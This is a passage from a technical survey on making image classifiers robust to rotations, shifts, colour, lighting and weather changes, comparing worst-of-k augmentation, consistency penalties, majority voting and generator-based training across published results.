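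Each penalized update uses two images instead of one, but the extra image alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Adding the original image to worst-of-10 training without a penalty lowered grid accuracy.

The penalty is still worth adding when there is enough compute for ten draws. It takes about four more units, while ten further draws take ten and probably gain less.

### The choice of penalty weight

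Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by its grid accuracy on the test set. This favours the penalized methods, because the best of several weights scores highest partly through luck on those particular runs and images.

The standard errors of the five-run averages are around 0.3 points, so if ten different weights were equally good, the best of the ten averages would exceed their true accuracy by about 1.54 × 0.3, or 0.5 points. This advantage is small next to a gain of 6.3 points, but it is as large as several of the differences between penalties and larger than the lead of one penalized draw on SVHN.

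The paper also plots grid accuracy against λ, and the penalized methods stay above the unpenalized ones over a wide range of λ. This is good evidence that the gain is real, since even a poorly chosen λ would have produced some of it. The plots don't establish which penalty is best, because that ranking depends on the peak of each curve. They cover only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so on a new dataset it would be safer to choose λ using images held out from training.

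### Penalties in later work

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, compared worst-case training with and without a squared-distance penalty. They exhaustively searched the same short lists of transformations as in their 2022 paper, so search quality does not affect the comparison. The penalty raised accuracy at the worst rotation from 60.1% to 64.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.0% to 98.8% on MNIST.

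The MNIST gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to the penalty. The unpenalized network classified only 94.7% of unaltered digits correctly, while the other training methods reached about 99%, so it had trained poorly in general. The penalty also lowered worst-case accuracy in one of the six combinations of dataset and transformation, from 67.1% to 63.3% for contrast changes on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that the search kept selecting the same two very faint versions of each image, and suspect that the network neglected the rest.

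Wang and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of measuring the difference between outputs and recommended squared distance over KL. On CIFAR-10 rotations, worst-case accuracy was 51.1% with squared distance, 46.6% with KL, and 49.0% without a penalty. Yang and colleagues found the opposite order for the two penalties. However, Wang's networks trained only on the original images and their 60-degree rotations, and the KL result varied by 4.5 points between runs. It is still unclear which penalty is better, so trying both is probably worthwhile.

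Selecting by penalty is also useful when most images have no labels. In *MaxMatch*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) make k strongly altered versions of each unlabelled image and train on the one whose prediction disagrees most with the network's own label for a mildly altered version. With 10% of the ImageNet labels, using up to three versions per image instead of one reduced the error from 28.7% to 27.8%. These are errors on ordinary test images, so they don't measure robustness.

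More draws did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the best k was 3 with 250 labels and 5 with 4,000 labels, and the gain shrank at 7. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest disagreement becomes harder to reduce as k grows. Some of the network's own labels are also wrong, and a larger k would enforce those errors more strongly. On ImageNet, the team drew k at random from 1 to 3 at each step so that extreme versions would not dominate early training.

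### Networks designed for rotations

Some network designs build in part of the consistency that a penalty trains into an ordinary network. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a plain ResNet-32 trained with one random draw and a KL penalty beat the rotation-augmented G-ResNet44 by 73.50% to 71.64% on CIFAR-10 and by 90.7% to 84.9% on SVHN. G-ResNet44's four filter orientations handle quarter turns exactly but guarantee little about a rotation of 8 or 20 degrees.

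They also tested two designs that estimate a transformation inside the network and undo it before classification. On SVHN, with random rotations in training, the Spatial Transformer Network reached 79.3% and the Equivariant Transformer Network 84.2%. They could not train either network to more than 86% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so they left out those results.

Yang and colleagues did not combine these designs with a penalty or a worst-case search, but Wang and colleagues did so for similar networks in 2022. They measured average accuracy over rotations from −60 to 60 degrees but trained only on rotations from 0 to 60.

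| Network | Ordinary training | Worst-case search with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Group convolution (the type used in G-ResNet44) | 38.5% | 73.8% |
| Spatial Transformer | 45.9% | 62.9% |
| Equivariant Transformer | 56.9% | 57.7% |

Group convolution gained the most from the combination and finished 2.7 points ahead of the plain network. The other two designs finished well behind it. The baselines are questionable, though, because the Equivariant Transformer scored 63.6% on the same nine rotations in the 2020 paper.

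### Estimating the transformation first

Yang and colleagues got their highest CIFAR-10 figures from a two-stage system. They trained one ResNet-32 to estimate the rotation and shifts of an image, and another to classify images, using random augmentation. At test time, the system used the estimate to correct each image before classifying it. Grid accuracy was 83.05% when they trained the estimator on images with black borders and 84.31% with mirrored borders.

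These figures depend on a shortcut that requires the original photograph and the attack's true angle, and a deployed system has neither. Suppose the attack rotates the dog by 25 degrees and the estimator predicts 22. The test rotated the original photograph by the 3-degree difference, which cuts off almost nothing. A deployed system would have to rotate the attacked picture back by 22 degrees.

When the researchers corrected the attacked picture itself, grid accuracy fell to 44.88% and 42.84%, below the 58.29% that random augmentation gives without correction. The second rotation cannot restore the corners that the first one removed, and it adds new empty areas and more blur. The classifier had never trained on pictures transformed twice, so some of the loss might be avoidable. A camera image with spare margin around the object would also lose less.

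### Majority voting

Engstrom and colleagues changed how the trained network classifies images without changing the network itself. For each test image, they draw several random transformations, run the network on each transformed version and output the most common label. The transformations use rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image size. The table shows grid accuracy before and after voting.

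| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% → 18.80% | 2.82% → 7.85% | 31.42% → 40.21% |
| Random augmentation | 95.79% → 95.32% | 58.90% → 69.65% | 32.90% → 44.46% |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 96.95% → 97.65% | 61.69% → 76.54% | 33.86% → 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% → 96.95% | 69.17% → 77.33% | 52.76% → 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88% → 98.47% | 71.15% → 81.52% | 50.23% → 56.23% |

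Voting amplifies whatever the network does at most nearby settings. If each of 11 independent votes is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 92% of the time, but if that probability is 0.4, the figure falls to 25%. Voting therefore helps with isolated failures, such as a dog that the network misclassifies at 21 degrees but recognises at most angles between 6 and 36. It does harm when the network fails at most nearby settings, as may have happened with the ordinary MNIST network.

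In every comparison, the network with the wider training range gained more from voting. An attack can rotate the image by 30 degrees and a vote can add 15, so the network may have to classify an image rotated by 45 degrees. Training up to 40 degrees covers most of these cases. It makes sense to choose a training range that covers the combined rotation from the attack and the votes.

Voting can replace some of the search during training. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation over the wider range reached 76.5% with voting, compared with 71.2% for worst-of-10 without it. On ImageNet, voting did not make up for the weaker training. Voting also adds computation to every classification, which eventually outweighs the saving in training. Over 80,000 steps with 128 images each, worst-of-10 adds about 100 million forward passes. The paper does not give the number of votes, but ten votes would add nine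 passes per classification, for a total of more than 100 million after about 11 million images.

The sources do not test voting on a network trained with a consistency penalty. The gains from the two methods probably overlap, because a network that gave the same answer for every version of an image would gain nothing from a vote.

### What a grid attack measures when the votes are random

Grid accuracy is well defined for an ordinary network, which always gives the same answer for the same picture. With random votes, the answer can change between attempts, and a grid attack makes 775 attempts. Suppose each of 11 votes is right with probability 0.9 at every grid point. The majority is then wrong only about 0.03% of the time, but an attack that draws new votes at each point finds at least one error on 20% of such images. With a very large number of votes, it would find none.

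Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe an attacker who repeatedly submits the same image. If the predictor is right with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p<sup>N</sup>. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that votes over noisy copies of each image. Its accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose, even with 100 copies per prediction. Reusing the same noise for every prediction stopped the decline.

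Engstrom and colleagues do not say whether their attack drew new votes at each grid point. If it did, 81.52% is the share of images classified correctly at all 775 grid points, where either the position or an unlucky draw of votes could cause an error. That figure is relevant when an attacker can keep trying, but it is too pessimistic for a camera that takes one picture.

Researchers have proposed two ways to get a more definite measurement. One is to test the average prediction. For gradient-based attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends attacking the expected output over the random transformations. *Stochastic Security* (2020) adds that an attack should count as successful only if it fools an accurate estimate of that average. Its defense, which was not a vote over rotations, needed about 150 samples for a stable answer. At 150 samples per grid point,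 a 775-point grid would take 116,250 forward passes per image.

Fixing the randomness takes less computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends it as a check that the attack works, while Lucas and colleagues recommend it for the deployed system. With about five or more noisy copies, their classifier was equally robust to a gradient attack under fixed and fresh noise, so the benefit came from combining predictions and not from chance. The result was less clear for a defense that removes noise with a diffusion model, where accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise.

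For rotations and shifts, a fixed list of vote settings would make the predictor deterministic, so grid accuracy would again describe a single classifier. The grid might also become more reliable. If votes are spread over 30 degrees, the votes for two pictures rotated 2 degrees apart cover almost the same range of angles, so a narrow failure between grid points would rarely change the majority.

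## Color, lighting and weather

Worst-of-k training extends easily from rotations to changes in color, lighting and weather, but its advantage over a single random draw looks much smaller there. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy under rotations and shifts by 10 to 13 points. For color and weather, the gain was 2 points or less in most comparisons, but few of them measured accuracy at the worst setting.

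### Changes with a formula

Four common colour changes have one parameter each. The table gives simple versions for pixel values x between 0 and 1.

| Change | New pixel value | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x + b | b, the amount of light added or removed |
| Contrast | m + c(x − m), where m is the image's mean value | c, which stretches or shrinks differences from the mean |
| Saturation | g + s(x − g), where g is the pixel's grey level | s, which is 0 for a grey image |
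| Hue | the same colour turned around the colour wheel | the angle, from 0 to 2π |

Background colour has three parameters, the red, green and blue values. For the MNIST digits, which are light on black, Robey and colleagues draw each value between 0 and 255, then paint the resulting colour wherever a pixel's value is 12 or less.

Changes to color and lighting can destroy information, even though they don't leave empty corners as rotation does. The software clips pixel values at 1, so adding 0.5 to the brightness sets every value above 0.5 to 1 and erases the differences among them. A large change of hue can also make the label wrong when the label depends on color, for example by turning a red traffic sign blue. As with rotations, the allowed range has to exclude such settings.

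With a single parameter, the search may have little to do. Suppose the loss rises steadily with the strength of the change. Worst-of-k then always picks the strongest draw, and for uniform draws between zero and the maximum, the expected strength of that draw is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of the maximum. That is 50% for one draw, 91% for ten and 95% for twenty. Training always at full strength would have nearly the same effect as ten draws, with no search at all. A search is more useful if the hardest setting differs between images, for example if darkening hurts dark photographs and brightening hurts light ones.

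In *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang plotted the loss for one ImageNet photograph against the parameters of five transformations, including gamma contrast (a nonlinear change of brightness) and artificial clouds. The curves had many peaks, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotations. Gradient ascent had little success on them, so Sehwag and colleagues drew parameters at random.

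*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses gradient steps to search over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. It has no k to vary, so it provides no evidence about the number of random draws.

### Snow and fog from a generative model

For snow and fog, the Model-based Robust Training of Robey and colleagues relies on a learned generator. It works in four steps:

1. Collect images without the change and images with it, such as traffic signs in clear weather and in snow. They need no labels, and the two sets need not show the same signs.
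2. Train an image-to-image network on both sets. The researchers mostly used MUNIT, which separates an image's content, such as the sign, from a short list of numbers that describes everything else, such as the weather. It can then rebuild the image with different numbers.
3. Freeze this generator and use the short list as δ. It has two numbers for small images such as SVHN house numbers, and eight for larger traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. Each number lies between −1 and 1.
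4. Train the classifier on labelled images without the change. For each image, draw k values of δ, generate k altered versions, and train on a high-loss version and the original together. (The published pseudocode chooses one round of draws for the whole batch, which is a weaker search.)

The numbers in δ have no fixed meaning. One may control the amount of snow, or several may control it jointly. The search is for the hardest picture the generator can produce, which may differ from the hardest picture that real weather produces.

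The quality of the generator therefore limits the method. Robey and colleagues tested this on a shift from low to high contrast in SVHN. They saved the generator at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training iterations and ran worst-of-10 training with each. The generator saved after 10 iterations produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained ordinarily, which reached 55.9% accuracy on this shift. Accuracy rose as the generator improved. Selecting the image with the highest loss may make a mediocre generator more harmful, because that image is probably one the generator garbled.

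A good generator can be reused across datasets. The researchers trained one on MNIST to change blue backgrounds to red, then used it to train a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters (K-MNIST). Accuracy on red backgrounds rose from 47.9% with ordinary training to 89.1%.

### Accuracy on a brightness shift as k grows

Robey and colleagues also plotted how results vary with k for a lighting change, which no other study discussed in this section does. They trained on dark SVHN photographs, used a generator that brightens them, and tested on bright photographs. The table compares training on the worst of k draws with training on all k draws.

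| k | Worst of k draws | All k draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 79.7% |

These figures are average accuracies on a shifted test set. Each bright photograph counts once, unaltered, with no search for a δ that would fool the network. A network might become much more robust to the worst δ with little change in this average, so the table cannot be compared with the grid accuracies for rotations.

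The paper does not report variation across repeated runs for this table, but the first row allows a rough estimate. With k = 1, both columns describe the same algorithm (one random draw plus the original image), yet their results differ by 0.5 points. If the other settings were equal, this difference is due to chance. The gain of 2.0 points from one draw to twenty is four times as large and probably real. The gain of 0.5 points from one draw to five and the drop of 0.7 points from twenty to fifty could both be due to chance.

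Other training details may matter more than k. In another table, the same paper reports 70.9% for worst-of-k training on a shift with the same description, about 12 points below the 82.6% for k = 10 here. The paper does not explain the difference.

The decline in the right-hand column may be due to how the pseudocode combines the losses. It adds up the losses for the k altered versions instead of averaging them, then adds a single loss for the original image. With k = 50, the altered versions therefore have 50 times as much weight relative to the original as with k = 1. With some optimizers, the updates also become larger. Either effect could have lowered accuracy. Averaging over more draws should only make the updates less noisy, so accuracy might not have declined at all if the k losses had been averaged.

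Selecting the worst of k = 20 draws and training only on that one takes less than half as much computation as training on all 20, not counting the generator, which runs about equally often in both methods.

The same paper compares worst-of-k with training on all the draws in 16 other experiments, on brightness, contrast, weather, loss of colour and background colour. The tables do not state k. Worst-of-k was ahead in eight, behind in seven and tied in one, with an average lead of 0.2 points. In seven of the experiments, the generator had learned from unlabelled images of the same dataset and the same shift. There, worst-of-k beat ordinary training by an average of 20 points but beat training on all the draws by only 0.9, so nearly all of the improvement came from having realistic altered images rather than from choosing the hardest ones.

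### Traffic signs in bad weather

Robey and colleagues ran their best-known weather experiment with k = 10 on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images with changes at five levels of severity. Their generator learned each change from unlabelled images of signs without it and with a mild form of it (level 2). They then trained the classifier only on labelled signs in clear conditions. For comparison, they trained two other methods on the same labelled signs plus labelled signs at level 2. The table shows accuracy at level 5, which was not in any method's training data.

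| Change | Ordinary training, extra labelled data | Adversarial training on pixel changes, extra labelled data | Worst-of-10 with generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Worst-of-10 training did best on all four changes, despite having fewer labels. In snow, its lead over ordinary training grew from 1.5 points at level 3 to 9.8 at level 5, so learning from mild snow prepared the network for heavier snow. But the experiment did not include training on a single random draw, so the whole gain may come from the generator rather than from choosing the worst of 10.

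*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison between training on one random draw and training on the worst of ten. It used the same kind of generator and small convolutional classifier on CURE-TSR and averaged over five training runs. At level 5, the two methods gave almost identical results.

| Training | Snow, level 5 | Rain, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
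| One random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten draws | 76.2% | 59.5% |

In the same experiments, the 95% confidence interval for a comparison between one random draw and a gradient-based search on snow was about 3 points wide. Differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points are far too small to distinguish from chance, but the experiments could also have missed a real gain of around a point. Ten draws also did not make the networks' confidence more trustworthy, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy was around 20 points with both methods.

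Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do not make clear whether their program ranks the draws for each image or for the whole batch. If it ranks them for the whole batch, as in the earlier pseudocode, a difference close to zero is about what one would expect, and worst-of-10 might have done better with a separate choice for each image.

The severity of the training images had a larger effect than k. On level-5 rain, the heaviest in the test, training on one random draw reached 66.1% with training rain at severity 2 and 59.2% at severity 5, possibly because heavy artificial rain hides too much of a sign that is only 32 pixels wide. Snow showed the opposite pattern, with worst-of-10 scoring 2 to 3 points higher after training at severity 5 than at severity 2. It seems sensible to compare a few severity ranges with one draw per image before using computation on more draws.

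### A test on the worst of fifty draws

Sehwag and colleagues used a test closer to the worst case, in which an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under a worst-of-50 attack. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on one random draw per image was about as accurate under this attack as one trained on the worst of ten, and by their count its training took a sixth of the time.

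They show this in a pair of training curves without exact figures, and they do not say which of their 24 transformations it concerns, so it could be a colour change or a rotation. The attack may also hide part of the difference, because fifty random draws often miss failures that occupy less than 1% of the range, and a better search in training might remove those failures.

On the strength of this comparison, the researchers used single draws in the rest of their experiments. These were enough for large gains on colour and weather. They trained one ImageNet network on all 24 transformations, with one chosen at random for each image. Average accuracy under the worst-of-50 attack rose by 22.1 points for brightness and gamma contrast, from 33.7% to 55.8%. For snow, clouds and fog it rose by 32.9 points, from 15.7% to 48.6%. (The paper's text appears to swap the starting figures for its two datasets.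 The ones given here match its overall ImageNet average.)

These networks still failed on about half of the images, so a stronger search might help. The study did not test whether ten or more draws would reduce failures from fog or brightness specifically.

### ImageNet-C results without a search

Robey and colleagues took the largest images in their experiments from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet test images with artificial corruptions. They made three random versions of each image and trained on all three, without choosing the hardest, so these results are not evidence about worst-of-k training.

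| Corruption | Ordinary training | Three random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 36.0% |

Each generator learned its corruption from ten classes of images, and the classifier was trained and tested on 50 other classes. A generator trained on snow in images of some kinds of object could therefore add useful snow to images of other kinds. But each test used the corruption that the generator had learned, so the gains do not show robustness to new kinds of corruption.

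The paper also compares these networks with AugMix, a method that mixes several randomly altered copies of an image. AugMix scored about 1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness. Random guessing among the 50 classes would score 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs. On fog, where AugMix worked normally, it scored 29.1% and the generator scored 24.6%.

The researchers also combined pairs of generators, again without choosing the hardest version. For brightness and fog together, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 58.8%. They passed the same δ to both generators, so the program cannot freely combine strong fog with a weak change of brightness. Separate values would allow every combination but double the number of parameters, and ten draws would then be much less likely to hit a small region of bad settings.

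### One colour change for a whole dataset

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, look for a sequence of colour changes that hurts a network on many images at once. The changes include brightness, contrast, sharpness and separate boosts to red, green and blue. Counting each change at each strength separately gives 211 options, and about 9.4 million sequences of three.

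Training starts with unaltered images. At intervals, the program draws 100 random sequences of transformations and applies each to the same sample of training images. It adds the sequence that gives the model its lowest accuracy to a permanent list. The program applies a random sequence from this list to each image during training.

The program's equivalent of k is 100, but it makes one choice for all images, while worst-of-k training makes a separate choice for each. On CIFAR-10, a search runs the network on 2,000 images for each of 100 sequences, or 200,000 forward passes. The network then trains for five epochs on 50,000 images. Training on an image takes as much computation as 3 forward passes, so the five epochs take as much as 750,000. The search therefore adds 27% to the computation for training, while worst-of-10 adds 333%.

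The permanent list also prevents forgetting. Worst-of-k training discards a hard setting after one update, but here the program keeps returning to it.

Volpi and Murino tried an evolutionary search too. It starts with ten random sequences, favours the most harmful ones, and recombines and alters them over ten generations. The table shows each trained network's accuracy on the most harmful sequence the search found for it. CamVid is a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

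| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 56.5% | 31.1% |
| Random sequences | 92.7% | 86.2% | 81.1% |
| Random search over 100 sequences | 97.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.7% | 91.3% | 82.2% |

Random sequences without search account for most of the improvement on all three datasets. Random search added 5.2 points on MNIST, which is clearly more than chance. Its gain of 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 means little, because the standard deviation over three runs was 5 points. Evolutionary search added 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, with much less variation.

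One reason may be that very harmful sequences are rare. On MNIST, most of 10,000 random sequences did little damage, but a few did a lot. A hundred random draws have a 9.5% chance of including one of the worst 0.1%. Evolutionary search found a sequence more harmful than that threshold after about 310 tries.

The test applies one sequence to every image, so it is milder than an attack that chooses the worst sequence for each image. Accuracy under such an attack could be much lower. Volpi and Murino also kept the number of candidates in their random search at 100 during training, so their results don't show how accuracy varies with k.

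Random search and evolutionary search improved on random sequences when networks were tested on data from other sources. Networks trained on MNIST digits reached 39.5% accuracy on SVHN with random sequences, 47.4% with random search and 48.9% with evolutionary search. On MNIST-M, which has colored backgrounds, they reached 75.1%, 81.5% and 81.6%. On USPS, where the digits differ in shape rather than color, all three methods gave between 83% and 84%. Hard color changes seem to have helped mainly where the new dataset also differed in color.

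### Corruptions absent from training

A network in use will encounter changes outside Δ. Data augmentation is still one of the main defences against them, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). But in the most direct test, choosing the hardest augmentation did not help against unfamiliar corruptions.

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) added a worst-of-5 search to AugMix, which applies random changes of random strength to an image and blends the results with the original. The modified version draws five sets of strengths and keeps the one with the highest loss, while the types of change and the blending stay random. The researchers tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, which contains 15 corruptions that AugMix leaves out of training.

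| Training | Accuracy on unseen corruptions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.46% |
| AugMix with random strengths | 62.67% |
| AugMix with the worst of five strengths | 56.89% |

Training with the worst-of-5 search scored 5.8 points lower than training with random strengths. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by almost the same amount, so the network seems to have become worse in general, not especially weak against corruptions. The search may have picked distortions so strong that the network learned less from them. The result covers only one network and one value of k, and a search over a milder range might do less harm.

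The *AugMax* method itself leaves the strengths random and uses up to ten gradient steps to find a difficult blend. In a comparison on a different network, it reached 66.35% on the same corruptions, averaged over three runs. AugMix reached 64.56%, or 65.02% with AugMax's special normalization layers. Searching for a hard blend therefore added about 1.3 points, whereas searching for hard strengths had hurt results in the other experiment. This suggests that the choice of what to search over may matter as much as how hard the search is.

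To measure how robustness transfers between transformations, Sehwag and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network on each one, with one random draw per image, and tested it under worst-of-50 attacks using the others. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without augmentation. Averages for the same group as the training transformation exclude that transformation.

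| Trained on | Geometric | Noise | Blur | Brightness and contrast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | +10 | +2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | +6 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | −1 | +3 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | +9 |

Training helped against related transformations but hardly at all against others. The average change outside the training group was −0.25 points, and training on blur made the network less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. The 20-point gain is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a group of only two transformations, brightness and gamma contrast, which are nearly the same.

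On the ten-class subset, robustness transferred slightly more, with an average gain of 2.3 points outside the training group. All of these networks were trained with k = 1, so the effect of more draws on this transfer is unknown. A larger k searches the chosen transformation more thoroughly but never exposes the network to a different one. For a camera that will be used in fog, adding fog or a similar transformation such as clouds to the training set is safer than taking more draws of some other transformation.

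## Accuracy on unaltered images

Worst-of-10 training has little effect on accuracy on unaltered test images (natural accuracy). In seven comparisons with ordinary training, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.6. Three of the comparisons come from Engstrom and colleagues, three from Yang and colleagues, and one, which used a wide ResNet, from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020).

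| Study and dataset | Ordinary | Random augmentation | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, MNIST | 99.31% | 99.53% | 99.48% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 90.02% | 91.34% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 75.96% | 65.96% | 76.14% |
| Yang and colleagues, SVHN | 95.48% | 93.97% | 96.03% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92.11% | 89.93% | 91.76% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 70.23% | 66.62% | 68.79% |
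| Raghunathan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Random augmentation lowered natural accuracy more than worst-of-10 did in five of the seven rows, and the other two were nearly tied. This is surprising, since worst-of-10 trains on harder images. Barbany Mayor also found natural accuracy slightly lower after robust training than after ordinary training, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

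### The ten-point loss on ImageNet

Engstrom and colleagues mention that augmentation sometimes lowers natural accuracy, but they don't explain why it caused a ten-point drop on ImageNet while worst-of-10 caused none. No later study seems to have explained it either. Engstrom and colleagues' other measurements suggest two partial causes.

One possible cause of the ten-point drop with random augmentation is that the network was probably trained without the usual random crops. Ordinary training without crops reached 70.8%, which would account for about half of the drop. On the black canvas, where rotation cuts nothing off, random augmentation came closer to training without crops, at 64.6% and 66.3% respectively, compared with 73.6% for ordinary training. The worst-of-10 network probably kept the crops, which would help explain why it lost no accuracy.

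The other explanation is that upright images without black corners had become unfamiliar to the augmented network. It classified 68.6% of randomly transformed images correctly, but only 66.0% of unaltered ones. Majority voting over slightly rotated and shifted copies of each unaltered test image raised the augmented network's accuracy to 72.4% and lowered the ordinary network's from 76.0% to 73.2%. This reduced the gap between them from ten percentage points to less than one. The augmented network had evidently learned more about these images than its accuracy on single upright copies indicated.

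### Mixing in unaltered images

Training on the original image together with the worst draw directly addresses a model's unfamiliarity with unaltered images. Yang and colleagues compared this with training on only the worst of ten draws.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy, worst draw only | Natural accuracy, mixed | Change in grid accuracy from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.03% | 96.56% | −1.5 points |
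| CIFAR-10 | 91.76% | 93.44% | −3.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.79% | 73.03% | −2.3 points |

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, mixing raised the network's accuracy on unaltered images by 1.68 percentage points but lowered the share of images it classified correctly at every grid point by 3.03 points. The tradeoff was better on CIFAR-100, where mixing raised accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points and lowered accuracy over the grid by 2.3.

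The mixed networks were also more accurate than ordinarily trained networks on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 2.8 points, but they took far more computation to train. A mixed step takes ten forward passes for the search and two full training passes, equivalent to 16 forward passes in total, compared with 3 for an ordinary step.

Mixing hardly reduces robustness when training includes a consistency penalty. On CIFAR-10, under ALP with ten draws, it raised natural accuracy from 90.1% to 91.1% and left grid accuracy at 75.9%. But the penalty itself lowers natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the mixed ALP network was still slightly less accurate on natural images than unpenalized worst-of-10. The paper's plots show natural accuracy falling as the penalty weight rises, and the researchers chose that weight based only on grid accuracy.

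More draws did not consistently lower natural accuracy in these experiments. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 20 raised it from 90.1% to 90.6% with ALP but lowered it from 90.8% to 89.3% with KL.

### Why robustness and natural accuracy need not conflict

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss also has the lowest possible natural loss. The theorem assumes that:

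- each image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions;
- the probabilities of the labels are the same for every image in a set;
- the network can represent any function that gives one output per set;
- training minimizes the true expected loss, which takes unlimited data.

The proof starts from a classifier with the lowest natural loss. Within each set, take the output with the lowest expected loss and assign it to every version. The label probabilities don't vary within the set, so this output is equally good for all versions, and the natural loss cannot rise. The new classifier, f, gives the same output throughout each set, so its worst-case loss equals its natural loss. Now let g be any classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Then

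$$L_{\text{nat}}(g)\;\le\; L_{\text{rob}}(g)\;\le\; L_{\text{rob}}(f)\;=\;L_{\text{nat}}(f)\;=\;\min L_{\text{nat}} .$$

The first inequality holds because every image belongs to its own set, so the worst loss in the set is at least the loss on the image itself.

Suppose the set for the dog contains an upright photograph and a tilted one, and a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The losses are 0.105 and 0.511. Raising the second probability to 0.9 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.105. If 5% of unaltered dog photographs are tilted, it also reduces the natural loss from 0.126 to 0.105. If none are tilted, the natural loss stays the same.

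The second part of the theorem applies when every version in each set occurs in the data and the loss satisfies a technical condition. Any classifier with the lowest natural loss must then give the same output throughout each set. In this case, robust training pushes the network towards consistent outputs, which natural accuracy also requires.

Training against rotations suits SVHN because house numbers appear in photographs at many angles, and a digit keeps its label when it turns by up to 30 degrees. Rotation also preserves labels in CIFAR-10, but most of its photographs are probably close to upright, so robustness to large rotations does little for accuracy on the ordinary test set. The results are consistent with this explanation. In seven combinations of penalty and training loss with ten draws, natural accuracy on SVHN was between 96.0% and 96.5%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.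 On CIFAR-10, it was between 88.3% and 90.8%, compared with 92.1%.

Even SVHN does not meet all the conditions. Its training set is finite, and the search produces black corners and steeper angles that the data may not contain. The same argument applies to random augmentation, since a classifier that gives the best constant output on each set of versions also minimizes the average loss over them. Yet random augmentation lowered SVHN accuracy by 1.5 points.

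Raghunathan and colleagues show that when data is limited, adding a correctly labelled example can make a model's predictions worse. In a simple linear case, the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example has features (0, 0, 1). Many weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If a second, correctly labelled example with features (1, 1, 0) is added, the smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>, the expected squared error changes from v<sub>1</sub> to (v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>)/4, which is an increase whenever v<sub>2</sub> is more than three times v<sub>1</sub>. Enough further examples would determine all three weights and remove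 the problem.

This mechanism seems to matter more for pixel changes than for rotations. In the same paper, adversarial training against pixel changes lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, and in a related experiment the drop in accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Worst-of-10 training on rotations and shifts did not lower natural accuracy.

Robust self-training also improved accuracy by adding unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels these images, and a second network then trains robustly on them and the original data. With 500,000 unlabelled images, accuracy with worst-of-10 training rose from 95.0% to 95.8% on unaltered images and from 73.9% to 75.1% on the grid.

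### Selecting the worst draw to improve ordinary accuracy

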